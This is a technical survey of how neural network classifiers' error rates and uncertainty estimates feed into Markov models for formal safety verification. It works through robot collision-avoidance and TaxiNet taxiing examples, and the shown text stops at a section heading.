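# Uncertainty estimates for neural network classifiers as inputs to formal safety analysis

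## What does a formal safety analysis need to know about a classifier?

Formal safety analysis uses a mathematical model of a system to compute whether, or with what probability, the system meets a stated safety requirement. It works well for ordinary software but is harder to apply when a machine perceives its surroundings through a neural network classifier, which is trained on examples to assign each input, such as a camera image, to one of K classes. Nobody can list in advance the inputs that the network will misclassify, and its mistakes affect what the machine does next. One common approach is to replace the network in the model with a small table of error probabilities. The safety result then depends on those probabilities, so it matters how they were obtained and exactly which events they describe.

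The example here is a small mobile robot from *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), which presents DeepDECS, a method for designing controllers around imperfect classifiers. The robot travels between two locations through a series of waypoints, for instance to carry goods in a warehouse, and another moving agent may cross its path. At each waypoint, a two-class network takes in five numbers (the horizontal and vertical distance to the other agent, and that agent's speed, angle and angular velocity) and outputs either "on collision course" or "clear". A controller then makes the robot wait or proceed. Collisions cause damage and delay but are not catastrophic, and the robot is required to complete its journey without one with a probability of at least 0.9.

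### The closed loop

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a system as four functions that run in a circle:

- Sensor: o = g(s, e). The true state s and the random circumstances e, such as lighting, produce an observation o.
- Classifier: ŝ = h(o). The network turns the observation into an estimated state ŝ.
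- Controller: u = π(ŝ). The controller picks an action from the estimate alone.
- Dynamics: s′ = f(s, u). The action and the true state determine the next true state.

The loop is closed because the action affects what the sensor picks up next. For example, a robot that waits gets another sensor reading. Peper and colleagues treat the controller and the dynamics as known and deterministic, so all the randomness enters through e, by way of the sensor and the network.

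Those two components are also the hardest to analyse. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input numbers. Formal proofs of closed-loop safety exist for systems with a handful of sensor readings, but they become intractable with inputs of this size. The camera is also hard to model, because a single aircraft position corresponds to a great many possible images, depending on light, weather and sensor faults. A faithful camera model would have to give a probability distribution over images for every position.

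It is also hard to specify what to prove about the network alone. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that it is not realistic to specify human-level perception formally in terms of pixels, whereas "stay 5 m away from obstacles" is easy to write down. Most existing verification of networks instead targets robustness, meaning that a small change to the input should leave the output unchanged. Robustness is useful, but a network can give the same wrong output for an input and every small variation of it, and Calinescu and colleagues note that robustness results do not establish anything about the behaviour of the whole system.

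Păsăreanu and colleagues replace both the camera and the network with a single random map from true states to estimated states. The map's size does not depend on the number of network parameters or the complexity of the camera.

### The table and the Markov model

Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, study nearly the same robot and publish a table small enough to work through by hand. They ran their network on 2,500 labelled inputs and counted the results:

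| True situation | Output "clear" | Output "on collision course" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (2,290 inputs) | 2,000 | 290 |
| On collision course (210 inputs) | 10 | 200 |

In this confusion matrix, each row holds the test inputs of one true class, and each column holds those of one predicted class. (Some authors, including Badithela and colleagues, put the true class in the columns.) Dividing an entry by its row total gives a confusion probability, the probability that an input of true class k is classified as k′. For a hazard detector, the two that matter most are the miss rate, here 10/210, or 4.76%, and the false-alarm rate, here 290/2,290, or 12.66%.

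These numbers go into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the present state. For example, if the controller proceeds every time the classifier outputs "clear", a robot on a collision course moves to the "collision" state with a probability of 4.76%. Two other probabilities describe the surroundings. Another agent is nearby 80% of the time, and when it is, the robot is on a collision course 25% of the time.

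The requirement must also be written in a formal language. Temporal logic describes how a system's states change over time, and its probabilistic version, PCTL, adds probabilities to these descriptions. In PCTL, the robot's requirement is P≥0.9 [¬collision U done], where U means "until". The requirement is met if, with probability at least 0.9, the system reaches a state labeled "done" and no earlier state is labeled "collision".

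Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a Markov model satisfies such a formula. PRISM and Storm, two widely used tools, return true or false if the formula includes a bound on the probability, and the probability itself if it doesn't. The robot example is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the controller proceeds on "clear" and waits on "on collision course", and let q be the probability of an eventual collision at this waypoint. One look leads directly to a collision with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.0476 = 0.0095. It leads to a wait and another look with probability 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.9524 + 0.75 × 0.1266) = 0.2665. So q = 0.0095 + 0.2665q, which gives q ≈ 0.013, and the robot gets past the waypoint safely with a probability of 98.7%. A model checker solves equations like this with one unknown per state, and Badithela and colleagues cite successful analyses of Markov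 chains with billions of states.

Fan and Lin report 93.51% from the same inputs. The chain gives exactly this figure if it keeps the label "on collision course" after a wait, and so counts a collision when the robot sets off even though the other agent has gone. The same reading reproduces their other safety figure for this waypoint. This labelling choice lowers the safety figure by five percentage points with no change to the classifier, so a good or bad result may come from how the chain is built rather than from the error table.

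Safety alone is also a poor requirement. A robot that always waits while another agent is near never collides in this model. With the times from Calinescu and colleagues' model, 5 units per wait and 9.95 for the trip, it would need about 30 units on average to get past one waypoint. Fan and Lin therefore also limit the expected time to 15 units, and false alarms count toward that limit.

Two extensions of the Markov chain are common in this field. In a Markov decision process (MDP), some steps are choices rather than chance events. For example, one can leave "wait or proceed" open and have the tool find the choice that makes a collision least likely. One can also let an unknown environment make the choices and have the tool compute the worst case. An interval MDP also replaces exact transition probabilities with ranges, which PRISM's *Uncertain Models* recommends when the probabilities are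 estimated from data. The tool then computes the lowest and highest probability that any values within the ranges can produce. If the robot's miss rate is between 2% and 9% and everything else stays as above, the probability of passing the waypoint safely is between 97.6% and 99.5%. When the model also includes choices, Peper and colleagues take the worst case over both the choices and the ranges.

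### What more data would and would not remove

The 4.76% miss rate in the table involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty. Even if the rate were exactly right, nobody could predict whether the network would miss the next collision course. The trained network is fixed, so it will keep missing about one in twenty as long as the conditions stay the same. Calinescu and colleagues put classifier errors in this category because the network does not learn during operation. The second is epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty about the rate itself, which was estimated from 210 test inputs. Testing more inputs would make the estimate more precise, but it would not make the network miss less often. Retraining might, but it would produce a different network, which would need its own table.

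Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, use this distinction to explain why ordinary MDPs are not enough. An MDP's transition probabilities express chance, but an MDP, unlike an interval model, cannot express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much data of the same kind is collected. In Young's construction, all the training data comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the label in a second region, and data from the first region carries no information about that bit. More samples from the first region therefore leave the uncertainty about the second unchanged, but a single sample from the second removes it. Similarly, ten thousand more daytime images will give a more precise estimate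 of a classifier's daytime miss rate but may leave its night-time miss rate as unknown as before. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes that the field replace the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because researchers use them for too many different things. For a safety analysis, it is probably better to ask the simpler question of which data, collected where, would reduce the uncertainty in a particular estimate.

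### Probabilities from the network, and why they do not fit

A classifier already outputs probabilities of its own, and it is tempting to put those into the model and skip the table. For each input the network computes a raw score z for every class, and the softmax function turns the K scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the robot's network gives "on collision course" a score of 2.0 and "clear" a score of 0.6, the softmax values are 0.80 and 0.20. The larger one, 0.80, is the network's confidence in its output.

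The softmax formula does not guarantee that that 0.80 matches how often the network is right. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the large networks of the time often failed this test. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while that of a much older 5-layer network was close to its accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one fitted number.

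The standard measure of the gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n test predictions into M bins by confidence, and in each bin B_m compares the share of correct predictions, acc(B_m), with the average confidence, conf(B_m):

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a classifier's predictions fall into two bins. One has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 54 are right, and the other has 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in both bins, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. This measure covers only the top class. In *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) distinguish top-class calibration from complete calibration, in which the predicted probability of every class matches its true probability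 given the input.

Yet even complete calibration would leave a mismatch, and it is the central difficulty in using a network's own uncertainty estimates for this kind of analysis. The softmax output estimates how likely a class is, given the image. The Markov model has to contain the reverse: how likely each output is, given the true state. Bayes' rule connects the two directions at the level of classes:

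P(output k′ | true class k) = P(true class k | output k′) × P(output k′) / P(true class k)

The difference is large in Fan and Lin's table. The network catches 95% of collision courses, but only 200 of its 490 alarms (41%) are genuine. The 41% also depends on how common collision courses are. They make up 8.4% of the test inputs but 25% of the encounters in the Markov model. At 25%, with the same miss and false-alarm rates, 71% of the network's alarms would be genuine. The rates in the table's rows stay the same when only the mix of classes changes, so they are suitable as transition probabilities. The share of genuine alarms changes with the mix, and confidence scores calibrated on one mix can be wrong for another.

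A confidence value also describes a single image, whereas the confusion probability, as Păsăreanu and colleagues define it, is the probability that the network outputs a given estimate for an image drawn at random from all those the camera might produce in the true state. The Markov model contains no images, so it cannot use a value that applies to only one. Someone has to sort labelled inputs by true class and count the network's outputs for each class, or do some equivalent averaging.

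A number of the right type can still be inaccurate. The robot's miss rate was estimated from only ten misses in 210 collision courses, and another 210 might have produced six or fifteen. The hand calculation also assumes that the network's errors are independent from one look to the next, although two looks a few seconds apart may show it much the same scene. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but that distribution could change with the weather, season or airport.

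## How are a classifier's errors turned into transition probabilities?

Dividing each count in a confusion matrix by its row total gives transition probabilities. The modeler must still choose the states of the Markov chain, where in the chain the classifier makes its errors, and what happens to inputs that the network probably misclassifies. Păsăreanu and colleagues publish a complete chain, including the program code, for TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network. DeepDECS splits the confusion matrix by the results of run-time checks, which gives the controller more information but also makes it easier to divide by the wrong total.

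### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

TaxiNet outputs two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A confusion matrix needs classes, so Păsăreanu and colleagues cut both ranges into bins. The position, from 8 m left to 8 m right, has five bins of 3.2 m each. The heading, from 35° left to 35° right, has three bins of about 23° each: left, straight and right. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from their industrial partner. The counts for the heading were:

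| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

The top row gives 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, 2,139/7,035 = 0.304 and 148/7,035 = 0.021. In PRISM's modelling language, these three numbers make up one command, shown here with plainer variable names:

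`[] heading=straight → 0.675: (estimate'=straight) + 0.304: (estimate'=left) + 0.021: (estimate'=right);`

The command applies whenever the true heading is straight. Each number is the probability of the update that follows it, and the prime marks a variable's new value.

Similar commands cover the other two headings and the five positions. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right by fixed rules that use only the two estimates. For example, it steers right if the aircraft seems to be on the centre line but heading left. The true state also changes by fixed rules. An aircraft that turns right while it is on the centre line and heading straight ends up one bin to the right, heading right. Then the next round of estimates begins.

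Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the probability of two failures. One is leaving the taxiway, P=? [F (|cte| > 8 m)], where "cte" is the distance from the centre line and F means "eventually". The other is turning more than 35° away from the line, P=? [F (|he| > 35°)], where "he" is the heading angle, which would make the aircraft hard to manoeuvre. Both formulas need a time limit because some failure is possible from every state in this chain, so the aircraft is certain to fail one way or the other over an unlimited run. The code therefore stops after a chosen number of moves.

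Solving the published chain by hand for three moves, starting on the centre line and heading straight, gives a 0.91% probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and a 1.71% probability that it turns too far. Drifting off to the right accounts for over 99% of the probability of leaving the taxiway. This typically starts when the network misclassifies a straight heading as left, which happens 30% of the time, and the controller responds by turning right. The aircraft is then heading right, and the network identifies that heading correctly only 52% of the time, a weakness that its overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show.

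The position counts include eight errors in which the network took a position on the left for one on the right, all close to the centre line, although Păsăreanu and colleagues give this as an example of the "blatant" errors that the network does not make. For the heading, the network classified 211 of the 1,972 right-heading images as left. These errors are especially dangerous, because the controller may respond by turning even further right. The opposite error did not occur in 2,101 images, so it has probability zero in the chain, but a zero count does not show that the error is impossible.

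### Adding a run-time guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a run-time check, which they call a guard. They applied decision-tree learning to a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns in the values of the network's last layers that are associated with bad estimates. An estimate counts as bad if it is off by more than 1 m or 5°. One pattern, made up of eight conditions, matched 755 of the images, and the network's estimate was bad for all of them. If an image matches a selected pattern, it fails the check and the system takes another picture. The system aborts after ten failures in a row.

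Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass. This changes the chain in two places. A new step leads to an estimate with probability 0.821 and to another picture with probability 0.179. The error probabilities now come from confusion matrices that contain only the images that passed. Accuracy rises from 70% to 76% for the heading and from 62% to 66% for the position. The failure probabilities over three moves, again solved by hand from the published code, fall much more sharply:

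| Failure within three moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turning too far | 1.71% | 0.76% |

The guard helps this much because it removes many of the most harmful errors. For example, the probability of mistaking a right heading for a left one falls from 10.7% to 4.8%. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the same probabilities for longer runs, and the guard lowers them there too.

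However, the model overstates how well the guard works in two ways. It assumes that the aircraft stays still while the camera takes new pictures, but a real one would keep rolling. It also assumes that each new picture passes or fails independently of the last, so the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But glare on the lens that spoiled the first picture would probably spoil the second too.

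### DeepDECS: giving the check result to the controller

TaxiNet's guard discards images that fail its check. In DeepDECS, Calinescu and colleagues keep these images and pass the check's result to the controller along with the predicted class, so the controller can act more cautiously when the output is doubtful. Since n yes/no checks have 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, they split the test inputs into 2ⁿ subsets, one for each combination, and compute a separate confusion matrix for each subset.

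They start from a Markov model of the robot with perfect perception. Its state records what the robot is doing, the true class k ("on collision course" or "clear"), the controller's current setting and whose turn it is. The turns go round in a fixed order: the robot moves, it observes its surroundings, and the controller decides. A software tool then adds two items to the state, the estimated class k̂ and the check result v, and changes two of the turns:

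- Observation: the tool multiplies the probability that the true class becomes k by p(k̂, v | k), the probability that the network outputs k̂ with check result v when the true class is k.
- Decision: the controller's choice may depend on k̂ and v, but not on k.

The state has to include the true class because it determines whether the robot collides, but the controller must not be able to use it. If the decision were modelled as an ordinary MDP, the tool could choose the best action separately for each state. It would wait when the true class was "on collision course" and proceed when it was "clear", even if the classifier's output was "clear" in both cases. The resulting controller would never collide, but nobody could build it, because a real robot receives the same output in both cases.

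DeepDECS avoids this by using the same unknown parameter in both states. For example, one parameter is the probability of waiting after a "clear" prediction that failed the check, whatever the true class. Calinescu and colleagues prove that in the resulting model, the controller's choices never depend on the true class. They decided against a partially observable MDP, a model for decisions under incomplete information, because the available tools could not handle their combination of constraints and objectives.

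One equation from their proofs shows how the classifier affects the result. If x(k̂, v) is the probability that the controller waits after output k̂ and check result v, then

P(wait | true class k) = Σ p(k̂, v | k) × x(k̂, v),

where the sum runs over all outputs and check results. For the robot, this means the whole network affects the safety figure through just two numbers: how often the robot waits when it is on a collision course and how often it waits when it is clear. The equation also explains why an additional check can never make the best achievable controller worse. The controller can simply use the same x whether the check passes or fails. This assumes that the probabilities are exact, though, and every additional check leaves fewer test inputs in each cell of the table.

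### Which total to divide by

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with 49,000 test inputs and a single check, which an input passes if the network's confidence after temperature scaling is at least 0.8. The two confusion matrices, side by side, are:

| True class | Passed, output "on collision course" | Passed, output "clear" | Failed, output "on collision course" | Failed, output "clear" | Total |
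|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 | 5,621 |
| Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 | 43,379 |

Their general formula divides each count by the number of all inputs of that true class, whether or not they passed the check:

p(k̂, v | k) = (class-k inputs with output k̂ and check result v) / (all class-k inputs)

For a collision course, this gives 0.410, 0.032, 0.496 and 0.063, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. Each is the joint probability of an output and a check result.

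The worked example in the paper instead divides each count by the total for its subset, so the 2,302 becomes 2,302/2,482 = 0.93, and the four values for a collision course are 0.93, 0.07, 0.89 and 0.11. (For the 0.07, the paper has 242 in the numerator where the matrix has 180, but the result fits 180.) These values sum to 2 because they are conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each output once the result of the check is known. They leave out how often the check passes, which is 44% of the time for collision courses and 61% for clear situations. Multiplying the first value by the pass rate for collision courses recovers the joint value, 0.9275 × 0.4416 = 0.410.

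The difference matters when the numbers are used in a chain. In this example, a robot proceeds only after a "clear" that passed the check. As before, another agent is nearby 80% of the time, and the robot is then on a collision course 25% of the time. With the joint values, one look leads to a collision with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.0064 and to safe travel with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.579 = 0.547. Otherwise the robot waits and looks again. The probability of an eventual collision at this waypoint is therefore 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.547), or 1.16%.

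If the conditional values are used directly, the outcomes of one look add up to 1.8, and waiting alone has a "probability" of 1.0143. The equation for an eventual collision, q = 0.0145 + 1.0143q, then gives q ≈ −1.01, which is clearly wrong. A less obvious mistake is to multiply the conditional values by the overall pass and fail rates, 58.9% and 41.1%, for both true classes. The outcomes then sum to 1, but the collision probability comes out as 1.57%, about a third too high. The check passes less often on collision courses, so a failed check is itself evidence of a collision course, and using the overall rates for both classes leaves this out.

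| Values used for the same controller | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| Joint values | 1.16% |
| Conditional values × overall pass or fail rate | 1.57% |
| Conditional values alone | No valid result |

For comparison, a robot that proceeds after every "clear", whether or not the input passed the check, has a collision probability of 2.8%. The more cautious robot is safer but waits an average of 0.8 times per waypoint instead of 0.5. The check is better at detecting false alarms than misses. The false-alarm rate is 5% among clear inputs that pass and 50% among those that fail, while the corresponding miss rates are 7% and 11%.

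It is not certain which values Calinescu and colleagues used for their published controllers. An earlier version of the paper, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), suggests that they used the joint values. It includes PRISM code for the robot in which eight products must sum to 1, and they do so only with joint values. It also charts the conditional values, and the caption correctly describes them as probabilities within each subset. The worked example may therefore just be an error in the write-up.

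The code printed in the 2024 paper cannot be exactly the code that produced its results. The printed robot model starts with the true class set to "on collision course" and counts a collision whenever the robot sets off in that class. A robot that finds no other agent nearby on its first look, which happens 20% of the time, would therefore be counted as colliding at once. No controller could then reach the required 90%, yet the paper reports controllers that do. The model files and data are public and are a safer source for anyone reusing the figures.

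Conditional probabilities are the right choice for TaxiNet's guard, because passing the check is a separate step in the chain and only images that pass lead to an estimate. The chain also uses one pass rate for all states, although the rate varies from 79% for straight headings to 95% for left ones. This does little harm here, because it affects how many new pictures are taken and the small chance of aborting, but not the estimates that follow a pass.

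### What has to be true of the test data

Both constructions assume, among other things, that the test inputs of each true class are representative of those in operation. The proportions of the classes can differ, so developers can collect extra examples of rare hazards, but the mix of inputs within each class must match. Calinescu and colleagues generated their data in a simulator that drew the other agent's starting position, direction and speed uniformly at random. In a warehouse where vehicles come down fixed aisles at a steady speed, the average miss rate over all collision courses could be quite different. The source of the 49,000 inputs is also unclear. The paper describes them as real values from the evaluation, but the test set it describes there is 20% of 20,000 simulated data points, or 4,000.

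The samples must also be independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that each test image is a separate random draw from all the images the camera could produce in that state. A thousand consecutive video frames from one sunny afternoon would contain far less information than a thousand separate draws. The samples must also not come from the training data, since networks usually do better on examples they were trained on. Fan and Lin set aside a data set just for measuring the network's errors, separate from the training, validation and final test sets.

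This method assumes that conditions stay the same as during testing. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and then used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this assumption by building a table for each environment condition and a Markov chain from each table.

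The labels must also be correct, and for rare hazards a few wrong ones can have a large effect. Across both subsets of the 49,000 inputs, the network missed 533 of 5,621 collision courses, or 9.5%. Suppose 0.5% of the clear inputs, about 217, were mislabelled as collision courses. The network would correctly call about 168 of them "clear", and each would count as a miss. The measured miss rate would rise to 12%, although the network had not changed.

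Finally, the model's state has to include everything that strongly affects the error rate. In TaxiNet's position counts, the network places an aircraft in the centre 38% of the time when it is in the outermost bin on the left, and 63% of the time when it is in the next bin inward. A model with only one "left" state would use 59% for both bins, making the network seem much more likely to misjudge an aircraft near the edge of the taxiway than it is.

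Even the published model simplifies in this way. It has separate tables for position and heading and multiplies their probabilities, which treats errors in the two estimates as independent, although a poor image could spoil both. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a single table for pairs of position and heading would be more precise. That table would have 15 rows and 15 columns, so its 225 cells would have to be estimated from the same 11,108 images. The leftmost position bin has only 398 images to divide among its three headings.

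## Which uncertainty estimates can a stochastic model use?

The robot's run-time check applies a threshold to the network's confidence, and TaxiNet's guard checks the values of the network's last layers for patterns. Researchers have proposed many other measures of how doubtful a single output is. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing among them by what the application requires. But a Markov model has no way to include a number that belongs to a single image.

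A stochastic model can use an uncertainty estimate in two ways. The first is to sort test inputs into groups by their estimates, for example those above and below a threshold, and count the errors in each group. The probabilities come from these counts, so the estimate itself need not be a probability. The second is to have the controller treat the estimate as the probability of a class and combine it with the information it already has, which requires the estimate to be an accurate probability.

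Four questions help to judge whether an estimate is usable:

- Can someone tie it to a frequency in a stated population, such as all collision courses in a particular warehouse?
- Does it separate right outputs from wrong ones?
- If the controller reads it during operation, does it arrive in time?
- Can someone put a bound on its own error?

An estimate can match frequencies perfectly and still separate nothing. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers* makes this visible by splitting the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability of an error and what happened (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), into three parts:

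Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), variance depends only on the network's error rate, resolution measures how far the estimates for individual cases depart from that rate, and unreliability measures how poorly calibrated the estimates are. If a network is wrong 7% of the time, assigning an error probability of 7% to every output would give zero unreliability but also zero resolution.

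The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a score indicating more uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Confidence and entropy

Raw confidence requires no extra computation, but it often does not match how often the network is correct. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. On 1,000 held-out images, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 92.4%. Confidence still separated errors from correct outputs well, with an AUROC of 0.923. The network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and only eight of them were among the 5,000 outputs with the highest confidence.

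Calibrated confidence, such as that produced by temperature scaling, matches the share of correct outputs on average over the population that supplied the calibration data. In a two-class network, temperature scaling never changes the order of inputs by confidence, so when inputs are sorted with a confidence threshold, it only changes the threshold. With a temperature of 2, for example, the inputs with a calibrated confidence of at least 0.8 are those with a raw confidence of at least 0.94.

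Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes:

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. If one class has 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, the entropy is 2.7 bits, although the confidence is still 0.5. Entropy is not a probability of error, so it can only be used to sort inputs. With two classes, it sorts them in the same order as confidence. Even with ten classes, Gogulapati found almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.9233 for entropy and 0.9230 for confidence.

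### Several predictions for one input

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during operation and runs the network several times on the same input, with different parts switched off each time. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, trained from different random starting points. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and typically draws a new set of weights for each prediction.

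All three methods produce M predictions for one input. Their average gives the class probabilities p̄, and their disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Suppose two networks both give "on collision course" and "clear" a probability of 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's prediction, so the disagreement is zero. Now suppose one network gives "on collision course" 0.99 and the other gives "clear" 0.99. The average is still 0.5 for each class, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. High entropy with zero disagreement suggests that the input is ambiguous, while high disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify it.

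Networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong class, so their disagreement does not measure how often they are wrong. Their averaged probabilities are often better calibrated than those of a single network, but this still needs testing. If the system acts on the average, it is using a new classifier that needs its own confusion matrix.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate deep ensembles highest of the three, both for calibration and for recognising inputs unlike the training data. They attribute this to variety among the networks, which arrive at different solutions from different starting points, whereas the variants that dropout produces stay close to a single solution. However, five networks take five times as much computation to train and run, and the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are calibrated.

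The ranking also depends on the data. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared methods on brain signals and found that Monte Carlo dropout was best at recognising unfamiliar inputs, while deep ensembles were not significantly better than a single network's softmax output. Detecting errors on familiar inputs is a different task, in which simple confidence is hard to outperform.

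Evidential networks need only one pass. They output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Parameters of 8 and 2 give the same average probabilities (0.8 and 0.2) as parameters of 80 and 20, but the larger total represents more evidence, so the distribution is narrower around the average. This "evidence" is not a count of real cases, though. The weaknesses Gillis and Trappenberg list include the difficulty of calibrating its scale and overconfidence on inputs far from the training data.

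### Stability, distance and situation

A local robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given radius changes the output. It can be computed from a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, show that the output cannot change within a radius ε if the gap between the two highest scores is more than √2 × L × ε. With L = 10 and a radius of 0.05, the gap must exceed 0.71. In a two-class network, a gap of 0.71 always corresponds to a raw confidence of 0.67, so this certificate is equivalent to a threshold on raw confidence.

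The proof concerns stability, and a stable output can be wrong. Kalita and Singh tested a related score, calculated by applying six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and recording how much the output and its confidence changed. Across 201 evaluations, this score was worse on average than confidence at detecting errors on clean images in every family of networks. For one common type, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

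The stability score did help when the confidence itself was distorted. When Kalita and Singh altered images slightly to mislead the network, the score separated altered from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC for confidence was only 0.37, which means the altered images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. The score also helped with noisy images, but the gain did not extend to kinds of shift that were absent from training.

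Distance-based novelty scores measure how far an input lies from known examples inside the network. Gogulapati measured the distance between the 512 values that feed the network's final layer and their average for the predicted class, which gave an AUROC of 0.822. Combining distance with confidence and entropy raised this to 0.881, still lower than confidence alone. These results come from one training run and a deliberately simple distance measure. Gillis and Trappenberg rate more refined versions about as highly as deep ensembles for recognising unfamiliar inputs, although two of them came last in the brain-signal comparison.

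An uncertainty wrapper estimates a network's uncertainty without using the network's internals. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) applies one to pedestrian detection. The wrapper measures factors that people can interpret, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to the pedestrian, and a decision tree uses them to divide situations into groups. The wrapper then estimates each group's error rate from data that were not used to build the tree, and reports an upper limit on that rate at a chosen confidence level. Another component estimates the probability that the system has left the conditions it was designed for, using, for example, its GPS position.

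A wrapper supplies both a frequency and a bound if the data are representative. It is weak on separation, because it gives two images in the same group the same number even if one is much harder to classify for a reason that no factor captures. The estimate can also jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 m. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. Random forests were the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret than a single tree.

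The error rate in each group also combines all the true classes, as does the error rate that Gogulapati bounds. Gogulapati looked for the largest group of outputs whose error rate was below 5% with high confidence. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold on entropy accepted 85% of the test outputs, of which 2% were wrong. With 250 calibration images, it accepted 71%, and no group based on the distance score could be shown to meet the 5% limit. This limit applies to the accepted outputs as a whole, but the network classified 97% of cars correctly and only 84% of cats. A Markov model needs the counts for each true class within each group.

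| Estimate | What the number means | Tied to a frequency? | Separates errors on familiar inputs? | Extra cost per input | Comes with a bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | Largest softmax value | No | Well | None | No |
| Calibrated confidence | Average share of correct outputs at that value | Yes, for the calibration population | About as well | Negligible | Only for group averages, from test data |
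| Entropy | Spread of the class probabilities | No | About as well | Negligible | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread of predictions with random parts switched off | No | Rarely much better than confidence | One pass per sample | No |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement among separately trained networks | No | Rarely much better than confidence | One pass per network | No |
| Bayesian network | Disagreement among sampled sets of weights | No | Rarely much better than confidence | Usually one pass per sample | No |
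| Evidential output | Amount of "evidence" for the class probabilities | No | Depends on training | None | No |
| Robustness certificate | Output is stable within a radius | No | Partly, through the score gap | Depends on the method | Only on stability |
| Distance score | Distance from known examples | No | Worse than confidence in Gogulapati's test | Low | No |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Upper limit on the error rate in this kind of situation | Yes | Only between situations | Low | Yes |

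Most of the "no" entries disappear if one sorts labelled inputs into groups by score. With any of these scores, the counts in each group give frequencies, and one can compute bounds for them. The score must still separate errors from correct classifications well and be fast enough to compute.

### Sorting in practice: the DeepDECS evaluation

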